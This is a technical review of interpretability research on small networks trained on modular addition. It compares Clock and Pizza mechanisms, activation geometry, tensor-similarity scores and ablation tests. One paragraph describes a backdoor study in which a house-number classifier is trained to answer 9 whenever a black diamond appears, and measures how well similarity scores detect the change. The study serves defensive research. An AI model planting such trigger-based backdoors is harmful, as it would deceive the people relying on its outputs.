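A disc-shaped outline alone would be weak evidence about the Clock model. An attention head outputs a weighted average of two vectors, and a weighted average of two points on a circle lies on the straight line between them. One head's output therefore stays within the disc however much its attention varies. The arrangement of the answers inside the disc is more informative. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues coloured each point by its correct answer, and the pattern was nearly identical in the Clock model, the Pizza model and MLP-Add. In all three, the cluster's total activation after ReLU was also strongest where a and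 b were close together on the frequency's circle, as expected if the phases are equal.

To test more networks, the study estimated the phases of individual neurons. A simple neuron's preactivation is largest where both cosines peak, so the input pair at that point gives both phases. If the phases are equal, the peak lies on the diagonal a = b. Because single peaks can be noisy, the study also used the centre of mass of the activations as a second estimate. The main text reports a total of 703 networks with one hidden layer across four architectures, but two appendices describe 703 networks of each architecture, which would make 2,812.

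They compared the resulting distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples that is zero when the underlying distributions are the same. Between constant and learned attention, the main text reports an MMD of 0.024 for the peaks and 0.018 for the centres of mass. An appendix gives 0.034 and 0.021 for what seems to be the same comparison. Either way, the values are small next to those for other pairs of architectures. The table uses the appendix values, with peaks as the estimate of the phases:

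| Compared architectures | Position of the peak | Distance of the peak from the diagonal | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| MLP-Add and constant attention | 0.097 | 0.303 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| MLP-Add and learned attention | 0.124 | 0.389 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| MLP-Concat and learned attention | 0.172 | 0.570 | 1.236 | 1.099 |

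For the last two columns, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues re-tested the older measures, computing gradient symmetricity on all 205,379 triples instead of a random 100. MLP-Add and MLP-Concat were at nearly opposite extremes on both measures, and the two kinds of transformer lay between them with considerable overlap. They conclude that the measures only detect whether the two phases of a neuron are equal, and that neither always separates constant from learned attention. The derivation for equal and independent phases supports the first conclusion.

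In places, the paper claims more than these numbers support. Its appendix calls the two kinds of transformer "very close to each other under all metrics", but its table labels the difference of 0.775 in gradient symmetricity as very strong. The appendix also says both transformers are far from vector addition, whereas the main text groups them with MLP-Add as nearly the same. The centre-of-mass results don't show which description is right. On distance from the diagonal, both transformers are slightly further from MLP-Add (0.77 and 0.75) than from MLP-Concat (0.70 and 0.64).

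The explanation is probably partly technical. MLP-Add's neurons lie exactly on the diagonal, so even a small spread in another network counts as a large discrepancy. The method also adjusts its scale separately for each comparison, which makes values from different rows only roughly comparable.

For deeper networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues estimated Betti numbers using persistent homology, which joins points closer together than a threshold, gradually raises the threshold, and counts the holes that last. They trained 100 networks of each kind with one, two or three hidden layers. In the first layer, the activations mostly formed discs in MLP-Add and both transformers, and they formed a torus in MLP-Concat. In later layers and in the logits, MLP-Add and the transformers had discs or circles, while MLP-Concat went directly from the torus to the circle.

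### The verdict for the formula and the transformer

Gromov's formula has independent phases, so each of its clusters is a torus. The transformers with learned attention that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined have discs. The verdicts are:

| Allowed maps | Formula and transformer | Constant and learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations and scaling | different | nearly the same |
| Invertible linear maps | different | nearly the same |
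| Linear projections | the same | the same |
| Continuous deformations | different | the same |

The formula and the transformer differ under invertible maps, which can't turn rank 4 into rank 2. They agree once projections are allowed, because adding the two halves of each torus point, (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₄), gives the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues base their argument for universality on this projection, and suggest that networks learn either one universal shape or a linear projection of it.

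However, allowing all projections makes the criterion very easy to meet. Any set of simple neurons at one frequency is a projection of the torus, because every such neuron is a combination of the same four numbers. Agreement up to projection therefore shows only that the neurons are simple and share a frequency. A cluster that did not depend on b would meet the criterion, since dropping two of the four coordinates is also a projection. A cluster with random output phases would meet it too, although it contributes nothing useful to the answer. The relation is also one-way, because no linear map recovers the torus from the disc.

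A stricter comparison would accept only projections that preserve the information needed for the task. The projection to the disc qualifies, since it merges only (a, b) with (b, a). However, it places nearly opposite pairs close to the centre, which reduces the network's margin. The formula doesn't have this weakness because its phases are independent.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have another argument that doesn't depend on projections. Modular addition maps a torus to a circle by

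(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃),

and they propose that all four architectures approximate this map through different intermediate shapes. They call this a hypothesis. It would make the networks alike in what they compute, while their hidden activations could still differ in shape.

### How firm the evidence for the disc is

The distributions for constant and learned attention differ slightly, with more neurons off the diagonal in the networks with learned attention. Most of the differences are highly statistically significant, with p-values that the paper prints as 0.0000, but a test with 20,000 sampled neurons per comparison can detect very small differences. The p-values are probably also too low, because many of the neurons come from the same networks and aren't independent.

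Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that in transformers with learned attention, some first-layer neurons aren't simple, because they combine the usual two cosines with a wave in a + b. They conclude that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity. The argument that the Clock's circle can't occur therefore relies on the approximation that all the neurons are simple.

Attention can matter more in other kinds of networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a model to generate an image of the answer from images of a and b. In that model, the values entering the MLP's nonlinearity already contain products of a wave in a and a wave in b.

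The shape of the activations is also hard to reconcile with the logits. Suppose the Clock model's neurons are simple. If the first two components hold more than 99% of the variance, the two phases in a neuron can typically differ by no more than about 11°, apart from any fixed offset. For nearly opposite pairs, the cluster's signal would then be at most about a tenth of its maximum. A ReLU layer without biases can't correct this, whatever its output weights, because its output shrinks in proportion to its input.

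The correct logits should therefore depend strongly on a − b, yet in Model B they didn't. The biases in the MLP might explain this, or the neurons with a wave in a + b might supply the signal for opposite pairs. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation. One could test the second by removing those neurons and measuring whether the logits of nearly opposite pairs fall.

Persistent homology can miss a hole with a small radius. An equal-phase network produces a ring of logits whose inner edge is close to the centre, which is easy to mistake for a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found discs in the logits of some networks, and every case they checked by hand was an error of this kind. The problem doesn't affect the distinction between disc and torus in the first layer, where the rank gives an independent check.

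All these networks were trained with p = 59, whereas Nanda and colleagues trained their transformer with p = 113. They also used only 30% of the pairs for training, compared with 80% for the two released models and 90% for the networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained themselves. It is therefore an extrapolation to say that this transformer has discs too, and a riskier one at frequencies 35 and 52, where two of its attention heads form products. Zhong and colleagues did find that their results changed little when they added an equals sign to the input, as in that transformer.

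The form of a neuron depends on whether one measures it before or after the ReLU. Nanda and colleagues fitted degree-2 polynomials to activations, while McCracken and colleagues fitted a degree-1 form, one cosine in a plus one cosine in b, to preactivations. Both fits can be right for the same neuron, although Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues present them as conflicting interpretations. For an exactly simple neuron with no bias, the degree-1 form explains all of the variance before the ReLU. After the ReLU, the best degree-1 fit explains about 74% and the best degree-2 fit about 98.6%, because setting negative values to zero introduces products of the two cosines. The good degree-2 fit in the transformer therefore doesn't show that attention multiplied anything before the MLP.

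## Comparing outputs, and what equal outputs leave open

Outputs are the easiest thing to compare, because nothing inside one network has to correspond to anything inside the other. But "the same outputs" can mean at least four things:

- Same answers: for each of the p² pairs, both networks give the highest logit to the same candidate.
- Same logits: all p³ logits agree, up to a shift and a positive scale factor. A shift adds one number to every candidate's logit for a given pair, so it changes neither the ranking nor the probabilities. Scaling keeps the ranking and changes only the confidence.
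- Same logits off the table: the networks also agree on inputs that don't encode a pair of whole numbers, such as a point halfway between the embeddings of 3 and 4.
- Proven agreement: a calculation on the weights guarantees that the logits stay within a stated distance of a formula, whatever the input.

### What a lookup table can match

Any two networks with 100% accuracy give the same answers, so comparing answers can't tell them apart, even if one of them only stores the table of sums mod p. Such a network can have one ReLU neuron for each pair (i, j), with weight 1 from a = i, weight 1 from b = j and a bias of −1. The preactivation is 1 if both inputs match, 0 if one does and −1 if neither does, so only the neuron for the actual pair is active. That neuron adds 1 to the logit of i + j (mod p). For p = 113 this takes 12,769 neurons, none of which has sinusoidal weights.

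Accuracy on held-out pairs is better evidence. A lookup table built from 30% of the pairs would contain nothing about the other 70%, so a network that grokked must have learned some rule, but high accuracy doesn't identify which one.

Comparing logits puts Gromov's formula closer to the lookup table than to the transformer. With all 56 frequencies, the formula gives every wrong candidate the same logit, so a shift and a change of scale turn its logits into the lookup table's 1 and 0. The transformer adds only a few waves, so some wrong answers get sizeable logits. Here are the idealized values for p = 113, with equal amplitudes at the five key frequencies of Nanda and colleagues:

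| Network | Correct answer | Best wrong answer | Standard deviation of wrong logits | Correlation with the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Formula, 56 frequencies | 56 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Five frequencies | 5 | 2.59 | 1.52 | 0.30 |

Cosines of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the 113 candidates, so the last correlation is √(5/56). The five-wave pattern explains only 9% of the variance in the spike, although both always give the correct answer. This gap comes entirely from the number of frequencies, because the formula restricted to the same five frequencies would match the third row exactly. Comparing logits therefore mostly repeats the comparison of frequencies.

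Networks that give the same outputs on the whole addition table can give different outputs on other inputs. Suppose the vector for a has ½ in positions 3 and 4, and the vector for b has ½ in positions 5 and 6. If the formula's unwanted waves cancel, its logits are the average of those for the four possible pairs, whose sums are 8, 9, 9 and 10, so 9 has the largest logit. In the lookup table, the neurons for those four pairs each receive ½ + ½ − 1 = 0, so none of them is active and every logit is 0. In a transformer with clean circular embeddings, 9 should also have the largest logit, because the midpoint of two points on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them.

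### The MLP as an approximate integral

Zhong and colleagues showed that the MLP in a Pizza network doubles the angle, but they had to run it on every input to do so. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for an explanation that would make this unnecessary. They judge an explanation by how much it reduces the work of checking the network, so one that still requires running every input has compressed nothing.

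The trained transformers have one layer with constant attention, 512 ReLU neurons and p = 59. The main one has key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. In most of its neurons, a single frequency explains over 96% of the variance in the preactivation and over 98% in the output weights. A neuron with input phase φ has an output phase very close to 2φ, as the phase constraint requires when the input phases are equal.

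With w = 2πk/p, and leaving out the factor in a − b that all the neurons of a frequency share, neuron i contributes

rᵢ · ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)] · cos(wc + 2φᵢ),

where rᵢ combines its input and output amplitudes. Now sort the neurons by phase and draw a rectangle for each one. The width is rᵢ, scaled so that all the widths add up to a full circle, and the height is the rest of the expression. The total area approximates an integral, the same one that gives the Pizza formula when the phases are evenly spread:

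∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), with φ from −π to π.

The trained layer therefore does numerical integration, with about 116 rectangles at frequency 12.

To bound the error, Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into ½x and ½|x|. The ½x part integrates to zero and is easy to handle separately because it is linear. For the rest, the curve

h(φ) = |cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)| · cos(wc + 2φ)

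never has a slope steeper than 2. At a distance d from φᵢ, the curve therefore differs from the rectangle's height by at most 2d. If rectangle i runs from vᵢ₋₁ to vᵢ, and the neuron's actual output phase is ψᵢ, then

error ≤ 2 Σᵢ ∫ |φ − φᵢ| dφ + Σᵢ rᵢ |ψᵢ − 2φᵢ|,

where each integral runs from vᵢ₋₁ to vᵢ. The second sum allows for output phases that are not exactly double. The bound contains no a, b or c, so one pass through the neurons covers all 205,379 logits. Once the amplitudes and phases are known, the number of steps grows with the number of neurons plus p. Brute force would take about 228 million multiplications for one of the MLP's weight matrices alone (3,481 pairs × 512 neurons × 128 dimensions).

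A refinement uses the fact that h repeats every half turn. Overlaying the two halves of the circle makes the rectangles narrower, and at frequency 12 it lowers the total bound from 0.73 to 0.59. The integral's average size is 0.85, and dividing by it gives the relative errors:

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proven bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

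All four bounds are below 1, so the weights alone show that this part of the MLP produces something like the predicted wave on every input. A bound of 1 would not show this, because a layer that always output zero would satisfy it.

The bounds do not show that the network answers correctly. If the four waves had equal amplitudes, then for a = b the correct answer would lead the best wrong one by 2.1 times that amplitude, but the four bounds together allow the lead to shrink by as much as 2.8 times the amplitude. The measured errors are small enough to leave the correct answer well ahead, but measuring them requires brute force. Yip and colleagues list as future work a bound on the whole network's logits that neglects no small terms.

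The bound is loose mainly because it assumes that every neuron's error pushes in the same direction. Uneven spacing between the neurons' phases also contributes. At frequency 12, neighbouring phases are 0.054 radians apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Gaps between randomly drawn phases would also have a standard deviation about equal to their mean, although Yip and colleagues call the phases roughly uniform. With 116 evenly spaced neurons of equal weight, the same method would give a bound of about 0.10 instead of 0.70.

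The pattern held in many other networks, but not all. In 100 of 151 training runs, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies, and the further checks cover only these 100 networks. In 78 of them, doubling the input phase predicted the output phase well (R² above 0.9) at every key frequency. The 100 networks gave 358 combinations of network and frequency. All the measured errors were below 0.1 in 82% of these combinations, for which the median bound was 0.40 before dividing by 0.85.

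Gromov showed that trained weights have roughly one frequency per neuron, and he also measured the phases. Yip and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they criticize him for showing only the frequency result, but he gave no bound on how far a trained network departs from the formula.

### A Pizza with the outputs of a Clock

When Yip and colleagues fitted the Clock and Pizza formulas to their main network's logits, the Clock fitted better, even though constant attention should produce a Pizza. The table gives the share of variance that each formula explains:

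| | Clock formula | Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| All logits | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Absolute-value part of ReLU only | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The explanation is a second, smaller wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. A neuron of frequency 12 also has some energy at 24, and one of frequency 22 at 15, which is equivalent to 44 for p = 59. The phase of the second wave is about 2φ plus half a turn. Through the ½x part of ReLU, these waves add a term proportional to

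−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is positive at c = a + b when a and b are nearly opposite, which is where the Pizza's signal is weakest.

A rough calculation shows how strong the correction must be. It replaces the Pizza's factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| with |cos(w(a − b)/2)| − λ cos(w(a − b)). Setting λ to 0.36 gives 0.98 for the Clock formula and 0.87 for the Pizza formula, close to the measured values. The signal for nearly opposite inputs is then about half its maximum, instead of nearly zero.

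This seems to conflict with Model A of Zhong and colleagues, which also has constant attention but followed the Pizza formula closely. However, they isolated one circle of the embedding at a time, which would have removed a wave at twice the frequency, so both results can be right. The correction might also explain why Model B's logits barely depended on a − b. Learned attention multiplies waves, and multiplying two waves of frequency k produces one of frequency 2k, so attention could supply the correction even from an isolated circle, though that would need testing.

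Whether the main network better matches the Pizza or the Clock thus depends on whether we compare neurons or logits. Its neurons have equal input phases and approximate the Pizza's integral, but its logits are closer to the Clock's.

### Tensor similarity

Every output comparison so far depends on a choice of inputs. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, propose a score that requires no such choice. They require the score to depend on the networks and not on sampled data, to ignore weight changes that leave the function unchanged, and to take little compute for large networks.

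To meet all three, they restrict themselves to networks that compute polynomials. The basic layer is bilinear: it takes two weighted sums of the inputs, multiplies them, and passes the products to the outputs. Gromov's quadratic network is a special case in which the two sums are the same. For an input vector x, the logit of candidate c is

Σᵢⱼ T[c,i,j] xᵢ xⱼ,

where the weight tensor T is a three-way table that already adds up the contributions of all the neurons. Reordering or rescaling neurons therefore doesn't affect it. Since xᵢxⱼ = xⱼxᵢ, one can also average T[c,i,j] with T[c,j,i]. After that, two networks compute the same function only if their tensors are equal.

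The inner product of two networks is the dot product of their output vectors, averaged over inputs whose entries are independent Gaussian random numbers. Nobody has to draw any samples, because the average has a closed form. For one layer without biases and tensors S and T, it is

⟨S, T⟩ = 2 Σ S[c,i,j] T[c,i,j] + Σ_c (Σᵢ S[c,i,i]) (Σⱼ T[c,j,j]).

Tensor similarity is ⟨S, T⟩ / √(⟨S, S⟩⟨T, T⟩), which lies between −1 and 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that it equals 1 if and only if one function is a positive multiple of the other on all real inputs. For deeper networks, they compute the inner product layer by layer, without writing out the full tensor.

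We can calculate the score by hand for versions of the analytic solution whose unwanted waves cancel. The two 24-neuron networks for p = 7 score 1, although no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. A network with five of the 56 frequencies scores 0.30 against one with all 56. Two networks with no frequency in common score 0, even though both are exact instances of the formula. A score of 1 is therefore informative, but a low score doesn't show that two networks work differently.

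A low score can also come from differences on inputs that never occur. If x denotes the entries that encode a and y those that encode b, the expression x₀² − x₀(y₀ + y₁ + … + yₚ₋₁) is zero for every pair in the table, because x₀ is 0 or 1 and exactly one y is 1. Adding it to a logit would leave all p² outputs unchanged but lower the score, because the score uses Gaussian inputs, which are not one-hot, and the expression is generally nonzero on them.

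Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a bilinear layer with 64 hidden units on modular addition for p = 113, using 60% of the pairs, and compared checkpoints saved during training. The similarity scores form three blocks, corresponding to the initial weights, memorization and the final solution. The function kept changing after accuracy on the held-out pairs had jumped to 100%, and the frequencies settled only near the end of training. Comparing answers would have missed these later changes. The experiment follows one network through training, so it doesn't test the score on pairs of separate runs or on a trained network paired with the analytic solution.

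Their backdoor experiment used photographs of house numbers. They trained a network to read the digits, then continued training with a small black diamond on 10% of the images, all labelled 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of the images with the diamond, while test accuracy on clean images stayed at 81%. To measure how clearly each score registers the change, they took the average similarity among checkpoints on the same side of the change and subtracted the average similarity between the two sides:

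| Score | Shift |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs works best if one already knows the backdoor's trigger. Otherwise, tensor similarity works best, but it is only modestly better than comparing raw weights, and the calculation assumes that one knows when the backdoor was inserted.

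This method covers Gromov's network but not the transformers of Nanda and colleagues or Yip and colleagues, because ReLU and the softmax in learned attention aren't polynomials. It therefore can't compare the formula with the standard transformer. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues doubt that any score can meet all three requirements for non-polynomial networks.

### Equal functions with different mechanisms

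Even a tensor similarity of exactly 1 doesn't show that two networks use the same mechanism. Since

xᵢyⱼ = ¼(xᵢ + yⱼ)² − ¼(xᵢ − yⱼ)²,

two squaring neurons can detect one pair (i, j). With 2p² such neurons, one can build a lookup table whose logit for c is the sum of xᵢyⱼ over all pairs with i + j = c (mod p). Gromov's formula, summed over k from 0 to p − 1, has the same logits up to a scale factor, on the table and for all other real inputs. One network stores waves and the other stores individual pairs, yet no comparison of outputs can separate them.

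In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analyzed this freedom in networks simple enough to solve completely. The networks have two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, so the output is W₂W₁x. As with a rotation of the residual stream, W₂ can undo any invertible change that W₁ makes to the hidden activations. On a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy, they constructed an optimal solution whose hidden activations form a picture of an elephant. Networks can also have the same hidden activations but compute different functions, because their second layers can differ.

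They also found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights ties the activations to the task and fixes the inner products between the activations for all pairs of inputs. Requiring the network to generalize well to new data, or to be robust to noise in the inputs, does not tie the activations to the task.

Two networks that compute the same function respond equally to noise in their inputs but can respond differently to noise in their weights. For example, a two-layer network can copy two numbers by using W₁ = W₂ = I. Another can multiply the first number by 10 and the second by 0.1, then undo both in the next layer. Input noise passes through the same overall function in both networks, so it causes the same output error. Weight noise enters between the stages, where the second network amplifies some of it. For independent inputs of equal variance, the added error grows with the sum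 of the squared weights, which is 4 for the first network and about 200 for the second.

These proofs cover only linear networks. Braun and colleagues tested ReLU networks on handwritten digits. They reshaped the activations of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image. In separate tests, they added superfluous neurons or rescaled existing ones while keeping the function exactly the same. Noise in the weights then hurt the altered networks more than the originals, as in the linear case.

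The same problem affects explanations of a single network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) asks whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability guarantee a unique explanation. It uses Boolean functions and networks small enough that every candidate explanation can be listed. One strategy is to find circuits that reproduce the network's outputs and then interpret them. Another is to start with an algorithm and look for activations that match its steps.

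A search of a network trained on XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy, each with 535.8 valid interpretations on average. A search that started from algorithms found 159 perfect mappings onto the network. By these standards, a claim that two networks share a mechanism could depend on which of many valid explanations someone happened to find for each.

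XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has very few chances to be wrong. Later work suggests that the problem also occurs in larger tasks, to varying degrees. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports alternative circuits in real models, commonly when the model's confidence in its answer is low and less often when it is high. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares 30 recurrent networks that track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All of them have 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of hidden units that carries the answer has two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in the remaining network.

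One pragmatic reply is that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets us predict and control the network well enough. Another is to set stricter requirements for the explanation or the network. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, instead test whether two models share an interpretation. Constraints on the network don't all help equally. In small networks trained on Boolean tasks, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* found only a weak link between methods that encourage sparsity and having a single circuit, while larger hidden layers gave significantly more equivalent circuits.

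For modular addition, a constraint on the size of the weights would help a good deal. With p = 113, the two squaring networks can be scaled to have identical logits while keeping the squares of each neuron's input and output weights as small as possible. The squared weights then add up to about 30,400 for the lookup table and about 2,100 for the formula with eight neurons per frequency. Weight decay would therefore favour the formula by a factor of nearly 15, but it would not determine the phases.

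## Testing the match by ablation and substitution

One can also interfere with the trained network while it runs and check whether the formula predicts the result. If it does, the formula and the network agree causally. There are three ways to test this:

- Removing what matters: performance should fall when one takes out something the formula needs.
- Removing what doesn't matter: performance should hold when one takes out everything the formula has no use for.
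- Substitution: performance should hold when values computed from the formula replace a component's activations.

Removing frequencies can rule out a lookup table as the network's mechanism. For p = 113, the table's logits contain all 56 frequencies in equal amounts. Removing the transformer's five key frequencies would lower the logit of the correct answer from 1 to 0.91 and raise the highest wrong one from 0 to about 0.07. The table would still get every answer right, whereas a network that relies on those five frequencies would fail.

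### What to put in place of a removed part

An activation can't be left blank. One can set it to zero, to its average over all inputs, or to the value it had on another, randomly chosen input, which is called resampling. The choice can change the verdict, and the network of 24 squaring neurons for p = 7 is small enough to show how. For inputs 3 and 5, the logits are:

| What changes | Replacement | Correct answer | Best wrong answer |
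|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 12 | −2 |
| One neuron | zero | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| One neuron | its average | 9.3 | 0.5 |
| All eight neurons at frequency 1 | zero or their averages | 8 | 1.6 |
| All eight neurons at frequency 1 | values from a pair whose sum is off by 3 | 4.4 | 5.6 |

The single neuron is the one with phases 225° and 90°, whose activation on this pair is 3.68, compared with an average of 1. Setting it to zero also removes its constant part, which normally cancels against the constant parts of the other seven. Removing this one neuron therefore does almost as much damage as removing all eight, because the unwanted waves of a whole group cancel. For the same reason, setting the whole group to zero gives the same result as replacing each neuron with its average.

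Resampling the whole group does more damage. The group still produces a clean wave, but the wave now peaks at the sum of the other pair. If that sum differs from the correct one by 3 in either direction, as it does for two pairs in seven, the network gives the wrong answer. Accuracy over all inputs is therefore 71%, whereas with zeros or averages it stays at 100%. The network can do without this frequency, but the frequency still strongly influences the answer, which a report of "no loss in accuracy" after deleting it would not show.

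### Ablating the trained transformer

Nanda and colleagues applied all three tests to their main transformer. To remove a frequency, they took the two-dimensional Fourier transform of the logits over all pairs and set the components at that frequency to zero. A wave averages to zero over all pairs, so this amounts to replacing it by its average. They report the following losses:

| Change | Loss |
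|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 433 neurons replaced by fitted polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Neurons reduced to their waves in a + b at the key frequencies | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Logits reduced to 40 components at the key frequencies | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Logits replaced by a fitted sum of five cosines in a + b − c | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Activations reduced to the ten directions of the output map | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
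| Those ten directions removed | 5.27 |

The loss in the last row is worse than guessing, since equal probabilities for all 113 answers would give 4.73. All the other changes leave the loss tiny, and four of them lower it. The discarded components must therefore act as noise that sometimes makes wrong answers more likely.

The drops in loss make the improvements look larger than they are. If a single wrong answer accounts for nearly all the loss, a loss of 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ means that the correct answer's logit is about 15.2 higher than the wrong answer's. A loss of 5.54 × 10⁻⁸, which is 77% lower, corresponds to a gap of about 16.7.

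The polynomial substitution is a demanding test in that it replaces 12,769 activations with a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency, which has at most 13 independent coefficients. But the coefficients were fitted to the network's own activations rather than taken from a formula fixed in advance, and the other 79 neurons kept their original values.

The two rows about output directions add less evidence than they seem to, because the result follows largely from the weights. The neuron-logit map consists almost entirely of ten directions, so activations outside them can hardly affect the logits.

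Removing the key frequencies one at a time is more informative, because the formula predicts the size of the effect. Suppose that all five waves have the same amplitude. The margins are then:

| Frequency removed | none | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2.41 | 1.46 | 1.44 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 0.76 |

The correct answer still has the highest logit after any one key frequency is removed. With the logits scaled so that the intact network has the measured loss, removing one frequency raises the loss to between roughly 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². The hand-derived solution therefore predicts a steep rise in loss but no wrong answers. Nanda and colleagues found a significant rise for each of the five key frequencies and no harm from removing any of the other 51. The predicted direction is right in all 56 cases, but comparing the predicted and measured sizes, using the network's actual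 amplitudes, would be a stricter test.

The second kind of test has a weaker record in other networks. Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on several tasks, four seeds each, and measured the loss after keeping only the components their algorithm uses (restricted) and after removing them (excluded). The tasks included modular addition and S₅, the composition of rearrangements of five objects:

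| Network and task | Original test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, addition mod 113 | 1.63 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.88 × 10⁻³ | 5.95 |
| Transformer, addition mod 113 | 2.67 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.12 × 10⁻² | 9.42 |
| MLP, S₅ | 1.02 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.21 × 10⁻⁷ | 11.72 |
| Transformer, S₅ | 1.43 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.44 × 10⁻⁹ | 17.77 |

Their summary that the restricted losses show no effect on performance holds for S₅, where the loss fell, but not for modular addition, where it rose about 400-fold in the MLPs and 80,000-fold in the transformers. The losses are still low enough for most answers to be correct. The increase may come from a frequency that the analysis missed. Dropping one of five equal waves would raise the loss to about this level, and a single bad run can dominate an average over four seeds.

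### Following the mechanism through training

Nanda and colleagues also ran two of these ablations on checkpoints saved during training. They computed the restricted loss after removing everything except the constant term and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. They computed the excluded loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. The reasoning is that a memorized solution should be spread over many frequencies, like the lookup table, so removing five should raise its loss only slightly.

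The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Passes through the data | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

In the middle phase, the network's answers barely change, but the excluded loss shows that its performance on the training pairs depends increasingly on the key frequencies. Grokking comes only afterwards, when weight decay removes what remains of the memorized solution. An ablation can thus detect a change of mechanism that comparing answers would miss for 8,000 passes.

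However, researchers need to know the final frequencies to compute these measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the sudden drop will come.

### Fitted neurons in deeper networks

McCracken and colleagues ran substitution tests on many more networks. They trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers of 1,024 neurons, using a grid of learning rates and weight decays with ten seeds for each combination. They fitted simple functions to every neuron's preactivations and replaced the preactivations with the fitted values. A combination passed only if all ten networks still had 100% accuracy.

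In the first layer, the fitted function is one cosine in a plus one cosine in b, both at the same frequency. Neurons in later layers receive input from every frequency found in the first layer, so their fit is a sum of such pairs, one per frequency. For MLPs, this fit was enough at every depth across most of the grid. Even the fourth layer of an MLP can work with preactivations that contain no wave in a + b, so the final ReLU combines the two inputs.

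Transformers passed with these functions only in the first layer. Many neurons in later layers also contain a second-order term, a wave in a + b, and accuracy fell unless the fit included it. With well-chosen training settings, nearly all second-layer neurons were best fitted without this term, but very little of the grid had such settings. When the fits allowed both kinds of wave, transformers passed across most of the grid too.

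Accuracy is a lenient criterion here. A network can lose more than half its margin when a single frequency is removed and still answer every pair correctly. A fit therefore passes as long as its errors stay below the margin, so the test supports only the claim that the network is close to a simple solution, not that it implements one exactly.

In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues report an ablation experiment on one MLP trained on p = 91. They deleted randomly chosen neurons from one frequency cluster at a time and measured the loss and accuracy. Two clusters each consisted of four fine-tuning neurons, which have half-integer frequencies that Gromov's formula doesn't cover. Deleting either cluster completely had little effect on accuracy, so the network can mostly do without these neurons, at least for this one seed.

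### What a passed substitution implies

Substitution results often serve as evidence that a network runs a particular algorithm. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The formula's values closely fit the activations at some site in the network.
2. Performance survives when those values replace the activations.
3. The values therefore contain everything about the inputs that the later layers need.
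4. The earlier layers therefore compute these values by the formula's steps.
5. No rival formula would have passed the same test.

Steps 1 and 2 are measurements, and step 3 follows from step 2 for whichever measure of performance one uses. The formula is sufficient at that site, but steps 4 and 5 don't follow.

Step 4 fails because a substitution overwrites what the earlier layers produced. In the deeper MLPs, each fitted value is a direct function of a and b. Once these values fill the last layer, the output no longer depends on the earlier layers, so replacing those too does not further test the whole chain.

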